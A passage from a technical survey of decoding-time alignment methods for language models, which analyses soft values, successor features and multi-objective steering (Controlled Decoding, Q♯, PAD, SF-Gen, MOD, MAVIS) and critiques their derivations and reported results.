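where the mean and variance are those of the reward over the frozen model's continuations. The further terms involve higher powers of 1/β and depend on finer details of the distribution, such as its asymmetry. If the reward is φ·w, the mean is ψ·w. The variance is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each one varies and which ones occur together. Doubling w doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the soft value is not linear in w. This conflicts with the claim in *PAD* that optimal values are linear in w.

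In the worked example, A and B have the same ψ but different soft values. With β = 1 and w = (−1, −1), the soft values are −0.090 for A, −0.135 for B and −0.210 for C. A's value is higher than B's because 90% of its continuations are clean, against 80% for B, so a policy that keeps steering can avoid toxicity and leaks with a smaller change to the frozen model's probabilities. If only toxicity or only leaks carry a penalty, A and B each have a soft value of −0.065. Adding the two values gives −0.131 for each token, which is too low for A and too high for B.

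The table shows the resulting next-token probabilities when the frozen model gives all three tokens the same probability.

| β | Value used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soft value (exact) | 0.352 | 0.336 | 0.312 |
| 1 | ψ·w | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.311 |
| 0.1 | Soft value (exact) | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| 0.1 | ψ·w | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |

At β = 1 the difference hardly matters. At β = 0.1, where safety has much more weight, ψ·w gives C about half the probability it should have. Most of C's continuations are clean and strong steering would lead to them, but ψ·w is calculated as if there will be no more steering. The lower probability could be useful if later steering is unreliable, but it moves the text further from the frozen model than the objective requires.

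An operator could store Σ along with ψ and add the variance term to ψ·w, but this works only when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards. At β = 1 it gives A a value of −0.02, when the correct value is −0.09. At β = 0.1 it gives +1.6, although no text in the example has a reward above zero.

ψ is enough in one case, when the only objective is a feature that is either 0 or 1. If the penalty is c and the feature's expected value is p, the soft value is exactly β · log(1 − p + p · exp(−c/β)). With two such features, we also need to know how often they occur together, which ψ doesn't contain. Seven features have 128 possible combinations, so exact soft values for every choice of weights would require up to 127 numbers per token instead of seven.

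### Controlled Decoding

The best-known method of value-guided decoding comes from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023). It trains a network called a prefix scorer to read a partial text and predict the reward of the finished one. The scorer learns the plain average, meaning the expected reward when the frozen model completes the text, so its target is the same kind of quantity as ψ·w. The paper writes this target as V*, a symbol that usually means the value of the best policy.

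Mudgal and colleagues prove that their decoding rule gives the best trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence for the next token, if the frozen model generates everything after it. They acknowledge that this is more restrictive than optimising whole texts.

As in SF-Gen, the scorer's training targets can come from finished texts or from its own predictions one token later. The version called CD-Q uses the average of these predictions, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. The scorer can then guide decoding token by token or choose between blocks. In the blockwise version, the frozen model writes K candidate continuations of, say, 32 tokens each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score and repeats.

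The experiments used small models from Google's PaLM 2 family:

- When the reward was simply the length of the response, blockwise CD-Q with 6 candidates did about as well as generating 50 complete responses and keeping the longest.
- When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, token-by-token guidance brought little improvement over the baselines. Blockwise guidance helped substantially, but choosing the best of K complete responses still worked better.
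- The scorers were mediocre judges of finished dialogue responses. They agreed with human preferences on 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that had trained them.

Plain averages are linear in the reward, so operators can add together prefix scorers for different objectives. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering toward helpful and harmless responses also made the responses longer, so they added a length scorer with a negative weight. This shortened the responses without retraining, but also lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also warn that alignment techniques improved safety inconsistently, and call for extreme caution in using them for safety.

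In theory, a prefix scorer is specific to one frozen model, just as ψ is. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that each new model needs a retrained scorer. Yet Mudgal and colleagues used scorers with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining, and the results were still on par with choosing the best of K responses. Related models probably continue texts in similar ways, and choosing between candidates only requires scores in the right order. A method that uses the actual probabilities, as SF-Gen does in its cap of 1 + Q, should be more sensitive to a change of model.

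### Q♯

Zhou and colleagues designed Q♯ (pronounced "Q-sharp") to estimate the soft value. They argue against using plain averages with an example that has two branches. The left branch always ends with a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the frozen model gets a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.05. As β goes to zero, guidance by averages always goes left and gets 0.1, while the best policy goes right and then steers to the reward of 1.

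They also argue that guidance by averages can depart further from the frozen model than the best policy does in this example, if the frozen model rarely goes left. Their calculation leaves out part of the best policy's KL divergence. After going right, that policy must pick a path that the frozen model takes only 5% of the time, which adds log 20, or about 3. Their conclusion still holds if the frozen model goes right more than 20 times as often as left.

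Q♯ learns the whole distribution of the final reward for each possible next token, rather than one average. If the reward is either 0 or 1, a single probability describes this distribution. For other rewards, the network predicts how likely the reward is to fall in each of several ranges. The formula then gives the soft value for any β without retraining.

Training also has to deal with the fact that steering leads to partial texts that the frozen model rarely writes, where a network trained only on the frozen model's texts may be inaccurate. Q♯ alternates between two steps:

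1. The steered model writes the beginning of a text, and at a random point the frozen model takes over and finishes it. The final reward becomes a training label for the part that the frozen model wrote.
2. The network trains on all the labels collected so far, which produces a new steered model.

The labels always describe what the frozen model would do next, so the target stays the same and only the beginnings change. In the mathematics experiments, a second round raised accuracy on validation problems by about one percentage point.

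The main comparison used two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (high-school competition level). A network with 1 billion parameters guided frozen models with 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the KL divergence from the frozen model in brackets.

| Frozen model and test | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
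| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

Q♯ was only slightly more accurate than Controlled Decoding, but it stayed much closer to the frozen model. The formulas explain much of this. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and another 40%, and β is 0.1. Controlled Decoding, which uses average rewards, multiplies the odds in favour of the better token by 2.7, while Q♯, which uses soft values, multiplies them by only 1.25. Because the rewards were 0 or 1, both methods could have started from the same probability of a correct answer. Their results differ because of how they used that probability, how they trained the network and which texts they trained on.

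The same 1-billion-parameter network also improved a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH.

Zhou and colleagues did not test safety objectives, and Q♯ makes only β adjustable. Its network learns the distribution of a single total reward. If toxicity and leaked data each subtract 1 from the reward, a total of −1 doesn't show which fault occurred, so changing their weights requires retraining. A modular version would have to learn the joint distribution of the separate features, and it could then also handle criteria that no weighted sum can express.

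### Scoring an unfinished text

To avoid training a value network, some methods apply an ordinary reward model to the partial text at each step. Such a model learns from pairs of complete responses to give the preferred one a higher score. Rashid and colleagues prove that this training leaves the scores of partial texts undetermined. A reward model could give every unfinished text a score of zero and still fit the training data perfectly. Decoding with that model would be unguided until the last token.

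Even a reward model that scores partial texts sensibly may rate only the text so far, when the value should reflect how the text is likely to continue. For example, a polite opening that usually leads to a threat should get a low value, although nothing is wrong with it yet.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train on partial texts directly, by assuming that if one response beats another, its first i tokens also beat the other's first i tokens. With enough data, the difference between two partial scores then reflects how likely one text is to end up as the preferred response. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-2 large as the frozen model:

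| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 |
| Controlled Decoding (token by token) | 0.32 |
| ARGS (full-text reward model on partial texts) | 1.57 |
| Rashid and colleagues' method | 2.36 |
| Best of 10 complete responses | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (PPO) | 2.41 |

Training on partial texts clearly helped here, but in dialogue with Llama 2 7B, the gain over the next-best frozen-model method that writes a single response was smaller than the standard error. A well-defined target helps little if the network estimates it badly, which may explain why Controlled Decoding did worse than ARGS on the summaries even though its target is well defined and the scores that ARGS uses are not.

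The remedy also has a theoretical drawback. Rashid and colleagues show that the resulting policy is a ratio of two different optimal policies, one for texts of length i and one for texts of length i − 1, so it doesn't match any single optimal policy over whole texts. The exact policy requires a sum over all possible continuations, which is the average inside the soft value.

How poorly full-text reward models score partial text seems to depend on where the text breaks off. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) cut responses in half and tested whether reward models could still pick the better of two. Standard models were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 84% to 94% on complete responses. Extra training terms that push each intermediate score toward the final one raised accuracy on the half responses to as much as 88.9%, with almost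 no loss on complete ones. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains a reward model to score partial and complete texts consistently.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, got better results from ordinary reward models by ending each segment where the frozen model becomes uncertain about the next token, which often marks the start of a new idea. At these points, the reward model was nearly as accurate as it was on complete responses. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) also reports that partial scores predict final scores better as the text grows, though it used only 50 prompts, and some of this improvement is inevitable because a longer partial text contains more of the final one. These findings are consistent with Rashid and colleagues' proof that training doesn't guarantee sensible partial scores, because a reward model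 may still produce them without that guarantee.

Nikulkov notes that the expected final reward for a partial text depends on the policy that writes the rest, and that in offline training this is whatever policy produced the training data. A safety component may be trained on responses from people or other models, and the frozen model may turn dangerous at points where those responses did not. Q♯ avoids this mismatch by using labels from the frozen model's own completions, but these labels must be generated again for each new model.

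## The linear reward assumption

A component that forecasts rewards accurately may still not be modular. Operators can change objectives by changing w alone only if every reward they want is at least approximately equal to φ·w. The strength of this linear reward assumption depends on whether the objective or the features came first.

The linear reward assumption is trivially true if every objective is itself a feature. For example, if φ includes measures of toxicity and leaked data, any weighted sum of the two is linear in φ. Removing and reweighting objectives require only this trivial case, because φ already measures those objectives. Adding an objective that nobody considered during training, without retraining, requires the stronger assumption that existing features can express it.

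Any reward is linear in φ if φ has enough features. In the grid experiments by Lehnert and colleagues, φ had one entry for every combination of state and action, so w was a list of all the rewards. The equivalent for text is one feature per possible text, which for 20 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary means about 10⁹⁴ features. We couldn't use a label for one text to predict the reward of any other. To learn a new w from a few labels, we need far fewer features, but a linear reward on a small set of features can't represent every objective.

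### How an error in the reward carries over

Suppose φ·w is not exact, but misses the reward of every finished text by at most ε. Under a fixed policy, the value of a token is the average reward of the texts that follow it, so

|Q(s, a) − ψ(s, a)·w| = |E[r(y) − φ(y)·w]| ≤ E|r(y) − φ(y)·w| ≤ ε.

The value is off by at most ε, however long the text is, because the reward is given only once, for the finished text. Any error in the learned ψ is additional. The same bound holds for the soft value because shifting every reward by at most ε changes the average of exp(reward/β) by a factor of at most exp(ε/β), and β times the log of that factor is at most ε.

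Next-token probabilities are more sensitive to errors in the token values. If one token's value is too high by ε and another's is too low by ε, the odds between them are wrong by a factor of exp(2ε/β). If ε and β are both 0.1, that factor is 7.4.

The bound also requires a small error on every text, whereas a regression only makes the average error small. Suppose 1% of the frozen model's texts give dangerous advice, and these are exactly the texts that begin with a certain opening. A w that predicts zero for everything has an average error of only 0.01, but the value it predicts after that opening is off by 1. In general, an average error of δ allows an error of up to δ/p after a partial text that the frozen model reaches with probability p.

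*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that performance guarantees are possible even when the reward is not a weighted sum of the features. An approximately linear reward can therefore be good enough, provided the features contain most of the relevant information.

### A new rule about dangerous advice

Suppose φ has two features, one for insults and one for threats, and an operator wants to add a rule against dangerous technical advice. A user asks about a boiler whose safety valve keeps opening. One answer recommends an inspection and another explains how to block the valve. Neither contains an insult or a threat, so both have φ = (0, 0), and every w gives them the same reward. The correct rewards are 0 for the first and −1 for the second. Even if we add a constant to φ·w, the best we can do is assign −0.5 to both,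 so ε is at least 0.5.

More labels don't help, because the features lack the information that separates the two answers. ψ lacks it too. If 40% of the answers after some token are dangerous but none are rude, ψ for that token is (0, 0) and Q is 0, when it should be −0.4. A rule that depends nonlinearly on known features is a different problem, which *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke, 2021) handles by learning the probabilities of future features.

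Learned features are less clear-cut than this example. SF-Gen trains 64 features together with the weight vectors of seven objectives, and its labels constrain only seven combinations of those features, one per objective. The other directions in the 64-dimensional space could include traces of technical content, so a regression for dangerous advice might work reasonably well, but training does not ensure it.

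The regression could also seem to work because it detects hostility rather than dangerous advice. If most of the labelled examples of dangerous advice come from hostile conversations, w will put weight on the insult and threat features, and the rule will miss the polite answer about the valve. An operator would need to test the new w on polite texts that are dangerous and on hostile texts that are harmless.

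Robotics has the same problem. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that learning only the feature weights makes sense if the robot has all the relevant features in advance. It argues for learning the reward without predefined features when a person's corrections match none of them. A language model's safety component could also learn its reward this way, but it would then need retraining for the new objective.

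### Learning a new w from a few labels

The closest evidence on new objectives comes from research on personal preferences, where each new user is in effect a new objective. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, independently proposed the same design. Everyone shares the features φ, and each person h has their own weights w_h. People compare responses instead of scoring them, so the model predicts

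P(h prefers y to y′) = σ((φ(y) − φ(y′))·w_h),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a score into a probability. Training fits the features and everyone's weights together, using comparisons that record who made them. For a new person, the features stay fixed and a logistic regression finds w_h. This is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues tested their version with simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs. Their model, based on Gemma 1.1 2B, had to learn its own features from the comparisons. With 10 comparisons from a new rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's preferences, compared with 50% for guessing, and with 30 it adapted well.

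Bose and colleagues also used real people. The table gives the percentage of new users' preferences that each model predicted correctly.

| Data | New users | Labels per new user | One reward model for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (most diverse setting) | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 real | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM (conversations with language models) | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

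The simulated users in both papers satisfy the linear reward assumption by construction. In PersonalLLM, for example, each user's score is a weighted sum of the scores of ten reward models. The results on simulated users show that the weights w are easy to find when the assumption holds, but the results on real users are a better test of the assumption itself. The gain on Reddit summaries is small. The gain on PRISM is surprisingly large, given that four yes-or-no labels carry at most four bits of information about a person. Some of the PRISM gain may come from better shared features rather than from the individual weights.

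Having so few labels also leaves w uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that such methods make personalization unreliable because they estimate each user's weights in isolation and as a single point. The problem is worse for rare safety violations. If the frozen model breaks a rule in 1% of its texts, 30 random pairs have a 55% chance of containing no violations, so operators would have to seek out violations or write them.

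One comparison in Barreto and colleagues' 2025 paper resembles the case of dangerous advice. They trained an ordinary reward model without telling it which rater made each comparison, then refitted its final layer for each new rater with 10 labels. The refitted model did about as well as the same model with no adaptation. They conclude that features learned this way can't capture how people differ. Another possible explanation is that 10 labels are too few to fit the final layer, which has about 2,000 weights in a model this size. An operator reusing an existing reward model's features for a new rule would face both problems.

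Their theory suggests a partial remedy. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the gap between training error and error on new users shrinks roughly like

√((V_within/n + V_between)/m),

where V_within measures how much the error varies among one rater's comparisons and V_between how much the average error varies among raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only V_within/n, so with a fixed number of raters some of the gap remains. If we treat each safety objective as a rater, training on many different objectives should help more than collecting many labels for a few.

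However, the theory assumes that new users come from the same population as the training raters. This is plausible for personal taste but much less so for safety, because people often write a new rule to address a harm that the old rules didn't cover.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues also note that handcrafted features for agreed measures such as safety should be easy to add. This is the trivial reading of the linear reward assumption again. Adding such a feature is simple in a reward model that scores finished texts, but a component that steers token by token must also learn to predict the feature before the text is complete.

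### How PAD uses the weights

PAD, the method of Chen and colleagues, applies a weight vector at every token. Its features come from a property of the tilted distribution, which we can rearrange to give

r(y) = β · log(τ(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so a model fine-tuned on preferences contains an implicit reward, given by the log of the ratio between its probability for a text and the original model's. The log of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so each token contributes its own log ratio. PAD treats these log ratios as a vector of features and multiplies it by w.

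Chen and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B in two stages:

1. They set every entry of w to 1 and trained the model to give preferred responses a higher total score.
2. They froze the model and trained only a small output layer that turns a stated preference into w.

The training data contained about 225,000 examples from three datasets, with labels for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness, humour, complexity and verbosity.

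In the first stage, only the sum of the features affects the training loss, so the labels don't determine how that sum divides into features. This resembles the training without rater identities that failed in the experiment above. PAD has extra information, because Chen and colleagues also write the preference in words before the instruction. The features can then change along with w, and the results don't show how much w contributes on its own.

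At each decoding step, PAD takes the frozen model's 10 most likely next tokens. It multiplies each token's score φ·w by a strength setting, adds the log of the token's probability under the frozen model, and picks the token with the highest total. Increasing the strength setting raised the rewards up to a point, after which helpfulness and harmlessness fell.

### Results on seen and unseen preferences

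The main experiment used a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to follow instructions and guided its responses, which were up to 128 tokens long. The table covers the P-Soups test prompts, with responses guided towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at the same time. Separate reward models scored the three qualities, and GPT-4 compared the responses with unguided ones.

| Method | How it works | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | GPT-4 win rate |
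|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | frozen model alone | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.93 | – |
| Preference prompting | states the preferences in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.98 | −1.28 | 76% |
| MetaAligner | trains another model to correct responses | 1.39 | 0.54 | −0.97 | 71% |
| Personalized soups | merges separately trained models | −0.72 | 0.73 | −0.30 | 81% |
| MOD | combines the predictions of separately trained models | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 74% |
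| PAD | adds weighted scores to the frozen model | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 78% |

PAD had the highest average score across the three qualities, but its whole advantage over the unguided model came from humour. PAD raised harmlessness only from 0.83 to 0.85, while prompting raised it to 0.98. PAD did better when harmlessness was the only objective, scoring 1.03 against 0.87 for prompting. With all three objectives, both methods had an 87% win rate for harmlessness when GPT-4 was the judge, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models' scores sometimes differ from GPT-4's judgements.

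The same reward model also guided four other models without retraining, and GPT-4 rated the guided responses better 75% to 85% of the time. PAD took about twice as long as unguided decoding and used twice the memory. Generating 10 complete responses and choosing the best gave a slightly higher harmlessness score, 1.09, but took about 10 times as long as unguided decoding.

To test unseen preferences, Chen and colleagues combined three new qualities (expert, informative and creative) and their opposites into eight preferences. GPT-4 rated PAD above both prompting and MetaAligner on all eight. This is encouraging for modularity, but the new qualities are close to ones already in the training data. That data had labels for complexity and verbosity, which overlap with "expert" and "informative", and the paper's sample training prompt includes a request for an "expert and comprehensive" answer.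 The experiment didn't test a new safety rule, which may not resemble anything in the training data.

### From fixed-policy values to optimal values

Chen and colleagues correctly derive Q = ψ·w for a fixed policy, then write the value of the best policy as w times a new vector, ψ*. But the best policy depends on w, so ψ* does too.

Two opposite preferences show why no single ψ* can work. Suppose a half-written answer is equally likely to end in detail or briefly, and a feature is +1 for detailed endings and −1 for brief ones. One user has w = 1 and another has w = −1. At β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.93 for both, because the best policy can steer toward the ending each user wants. If the value were linear in w, a value of 0.93 for one user would mean −0.93 for the other.

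PAD also assumes that the log of each next-token probability is a weighted sum with weights w. This can't hold exactly for every w. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, doubling w doubles their log-probabilities, which makes each probability 25%, so they total 50% instead of 100%. Rescaling them to total 100% doesn't change which token ranks highest at that step. But training adds up log ratios over whole responses, and the rescaling terms differ between responses, so they don't cancel.

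The assumption is nearly right for whole texts, because w enters the log of the tilted distribution only through φ·w/β and through log Z, which is the same for all texts. It fails for individual tokens because their probabilities depend on soft values, which are not linear in w. PAD can still work as a learned scoring rule, but its derivation doesn't show that a new w gives the best policy for a new objective.

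### The transfer bound

Chen and colleagues also offer a guarantee for new preferences. If the stored policies are optimal for weights w₁ to w_n, they bound the loss on new weights w by

H · φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖,

where H is the maximum length and φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector. The loss should therefore be small if some stored preference is close to the new one.

The bound comes from Barreto and colleagues' 2016 paper, whose version has an extra factor of 2 and a term for errors in the stored values. The factor of 2 is needed because new weights can both lower the reward of the text an old policy prefers and raise the reward of a text it passes over. The error term matters because the stored values are learned estimates. The theorem also describes a different procedure from PAD's algorithm, which trains a single reward model and never takes the maximum over several stored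 policies.

Even the correct bound is of little use when an objective is removed. If the features describe only the finished text, the factor H disappears and the loss is at most 2 · φ_max · ‖w − wⱼ‖, plus estimation errors. In the worked example, removing the toxicity objective changes the weights from (−1, −1) to (0, −1), a distance of 1. A text with both faults has a feature vector of length √2, so φ_max is √2 and the bound is about 2.8. But the only remaining penalty is 1 for a leak, so no policy could lose more than 1.

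## Combining several objectives

To apply several objectives at once, an operator must combine their values into one decision about the next token, even if every objective is linear in the features. The combination rule largely determines whether changing one objective disturbs the others. Operators can also add steering vectors together, but that changes the model's internal activations rather than its output probabilities.

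### Averages and minimums

The simplest way to combine objectives is to add their rewards. For SF-Gen, Cao and colleagues consider dividing this sum by the number of objectives, which keeps the combined reward between −1 and 0. Since values are linear in the reward, the combined Q is then the average of the separate Qs and can be computed with a single dot product, using the averaged weight vector.

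Averaging dilutes each objective. Suppose 90% of the texts that follow a token contain a threat, and none contain insults or sexual content. The three Qs are −0.9, 0 and 0, so their average is −0.3 and SF-Gen's cap of 1 + Q is 0.7. With the threat objective alone, the cap would be 0.1. Each added irrelevant objective raises the cap. With seven objectives, a token that always leads to a threat and never to any other violation would have a cap of 0.86.

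Cao and colleagues therefore use the lowest of the Qs, which gives a cap of 0.1 here. To meet the safety condition for every objective, a token's probability has to stay below every cap, and the minimum is the loosest rule that achieves this. Adding the Qs without dividing by their number would also meet the condition, since no Q is positive, but it can be far too strict. If 20% of the texts violate five objectives each and the other 80% are harmless, the sum is −1 and the cap is zero.

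The minimum of several Q-values is not a linear function of them, so no single weight vector w can reproduce it. For example, two tokens with Q-values of (−0.9, 0) and (0, −0.9) both have a minimum of −0.9. Any linear rule that gives both tokens −0.9 must also give −0.9 to a token halfway between them, with Q-values of (−0.45, −0.45), but that token's minimum is −0.45. SF-Gen therefore computes one dot product per objective and takes the smallest result.

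SF-Gen's minimum also has no weights, so an operator can't make leaks count three times as much as the other objectives. Multiplying the leak objective's Q by 3 before taking the minimum would make its cap stricter, but Cao and colleagues don't test this.

### How SF-Gen's objectives affect each other

To test combinations, Cao and colleagues picked 500 openings that often led GPT-2 large to write identity attacks, threats and sexual content. The table gives the highest score among 25 continuations, averaged over the openings.

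| Objectives in force | Attack | Threat | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Attack | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Threat | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Sexual content | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Attack and threat | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Attack and sexual content | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Threat and sexual content | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

Cao and colleagues write that combining two objectives greatly reduces the corresponding harms "without affecting the other". This is true of two of the three pairs, but when SF-Gen controls threats and sexual content together, both scores are higher than when it controls each alone. The threat score is 0.25 instead of 0.18, and the sexual content score is 0.45 instead of 0.33. These differences are too large to be chance variation between openings, because the four scores have standard deviations of at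 most 0.18 and, with 500 openings, standard errors of at most about 0.008.

One possible cause is that the probability taken from a capped token goes to other tokens, and a token that avoids a threat may lead to sexual content. That doesn't explain why adding a third objective brings both scores back down, to 0.13 and 0.34. The paper offers no explanation.

Controlling one objective can also improve the scores on others. Controlling only sexual content cut the threat score from 0.48 to 0.35 and the attack score from 0.50 to 0.35. Some texts probably have several faults at once, and the classifier may give hostile sexual language high scores on all three attributes.

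The last two rows are the most worrying for modularity. When an operator starts with all three objectives and removes the one for attacks, the threat score rises from 0.13 to 0.25 and the sexual content score from 0.34 to 0.45, even though the weight vectors for threats and sexual content stay the same. SF-Gen therefore lets an operator remove an objective without retraining, but in this case doing so weakens control over the other two.

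### What weighted sums miss

Most other methods do use weighted sums, which have a limitation of their own. Suppose someone asks how to contact a neighbour, and three answers are possible. We score each for helpfulness and privacy:

- Giving the neighbour's phone number and address scores (1, 0).
- Refusing scores (0, 1).
- Suggesting a note through the door, with no personal details, scores (0.4, 0.4).

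Suppose two objectives are combined by a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. One answer scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. The third answer's total is always 0.4, and it is never the highest because the larger weight is at least 0.5, which gives one of the other answers a total of at least 0.5. This happens even though neither of the other answers is better than the third on both objectives. Ranking each answer by its lower score would instead put the third answer first.

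Choosing at random between the first two answers gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which look better than the compromise, but the average doesn't show that each answer fails one objective completely. To limit how often this happens, an operator needs a threshold and a multiplier that adjusts the weight until the output meets the threshold.

Sampling reduces the problem, because the tilted distribution doesn't put all its probability on the best answer. If the frozen model gives each answer a third of the probability and both weights are 0.5, the compromise has a probability of 31% at β = 1, 16% at β = 0.1 and only 0.002% at β = 0.01. If the frozen model instead gives the compromise 80% and the others 10% each, its probability is 60% at β = 0.1. With equal weights, the compromise is always less likely than in the frozen model, and the effect grows as safety gets more weight relative to the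 KL penalty.

### One tuned model per objective

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine whole models. Their method, MOD (multi-objective decoding), fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each objective. With a KL penalty, the ideal copy for objective i is the tilted distribution, in which πᵢ(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β). If the weights add up to one, then

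π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ · … ∝ π₀(y) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …)/β).

The exponents of π₀ add up to one, so the product is exactly the tilted distribution for the weighted reward. An operator can choose new weights without retraining and without access to the reward functions.

Combining the tuned models requires the KL penalty, because without it each model would always write the text that scores highest on its own objective, and its probabilities would contain no information about the other texts. Shi and colleagues show this with an example of two objectives and four texts. For each objective, the highest-scoring text scores 1 on that objective and −1 on the other. Of the two remaining texts, one scores 0.5 on both objectives and the other scores 0 on both. Neither tuned model ever writes either of these two texts, so a method that only combines the models cannot identify the one scoring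 0.5 as the good compromise.

The formula is exact for whole texts, but MOD applies it token by token and picks the top token each time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce performance.

MOD combines the tuned models' predictions, while rewarded soups averages their parameters. With Llama 2 7B and equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups. Retraining the model for each set of weights gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour than MOD did, but took more compute.

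They also combined three models that other researchers had tuned for coding, safety and general quality. The table gives scores on coding and mathematics tests, and a toxicity score (lower is better).

| Weights (coding, safety, general) | Coding | Mathematics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.7 | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 0 |
| General model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
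| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 0.58 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 0.01 |

The first combination codes better than the coding model and is much less toxic. But a combination with roughly equal weights codes worse than all three original models. The safety and coding weights therefore can't be set independently, and operators would need to test each combination.

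MOD also works with negative weights, so anyone who can set the weights can use a model tuned for safety to steer the output toward harmful text. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues raised the weight of a helpful model from 1 to 5 and lowered that of a harmless model from 0 to −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combination enthusiastically answered a question about burning down a house.

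### One small value model per objective

MAVIS avoids tuning several large models by training one small value model per objective, starting from TinyLlama, to guide a frozen Llama 2 model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. At each step, every value model scores the Llama 2 model's most likely next tokens. MAVIS takes a weighted sum of each token's scores, with weights set by the operator, multiplies the token's probability by exp(combined score/β), and samples from the result.

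A value model first learns from texts that the frozen model wrote. The training procedure branches each text at random points, and the target for a partial text is the average reward of its completions. In the next round, the newly trained value model steers the frozen model's writing, so the targets become average rewards under steering. Steering also makes rare, high-reward continuations more common in the training data. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training the value model took four rounds for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and two for humour.

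However, each value model learns to predict the outcome when only its own objective steers the text, but in use several objectives steer at once. In the earlier example of a half-written answer that could end either briefly or in detail, the soft value was 0.93 for either preference. With equal weights, MAVIS's formula gives the answer a combined value of 0.93. The correct value is 0, because every ending scores 1 on one objective and −1 on the other. MAVIS therefore overrates partial texts that could satisfy either objective but not both. MOD makes the same error when it multiplies next-token probabilities.

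Despite this, MAVIS gave better trade-offs than MOD and rewarded soups on dialogue and summaries, and matched or exceeded models that the researchers retrained for each set of weights. They then asked a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, to compare responses with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Compared with | MAVIS win rate, 7B model | MAVIS win rate, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
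| MOD | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| Rewarded soups | 67.5% | 62% |
| MOODPO (fine-tuned to follow weights stated in the prompt) | 35.5% | 62% |

There were only 100 prompts, so MAVIS's lead over MOD with the smaller model could be chance. A more serious flaw in the reward comparison is that the researchers kept adding training rounds until MAVIS scored higher than the baselines on the test prompts, at a similar or lower KL divergence. This makes MAVIS likely to win on those prompts, but it might do less well on new ones.

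MOODPO clearly beat MAVIS in one setting but responded much less to changes in the weights. An operator with fixed objectives might prefer MOODPO. MAVIS's advantage is that adding an objective requires only a new value model. However, according to the MAVIS paper, training MAVIS is more complex than fine-tuning one model per objective and may take longer.

### Letting an algorithm choose the weights

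Choosing weights in advance is difficult if nobody knows which objective will suffer. In RMOD, the method of Son and colleagues, the operator doesn't set them at all. It repeats four steps:

1. The frozen model writes several candidate continuations, typically 16 candidates of 16 tokens each.
2. One value function per objective predicts the final reward of each candidate.
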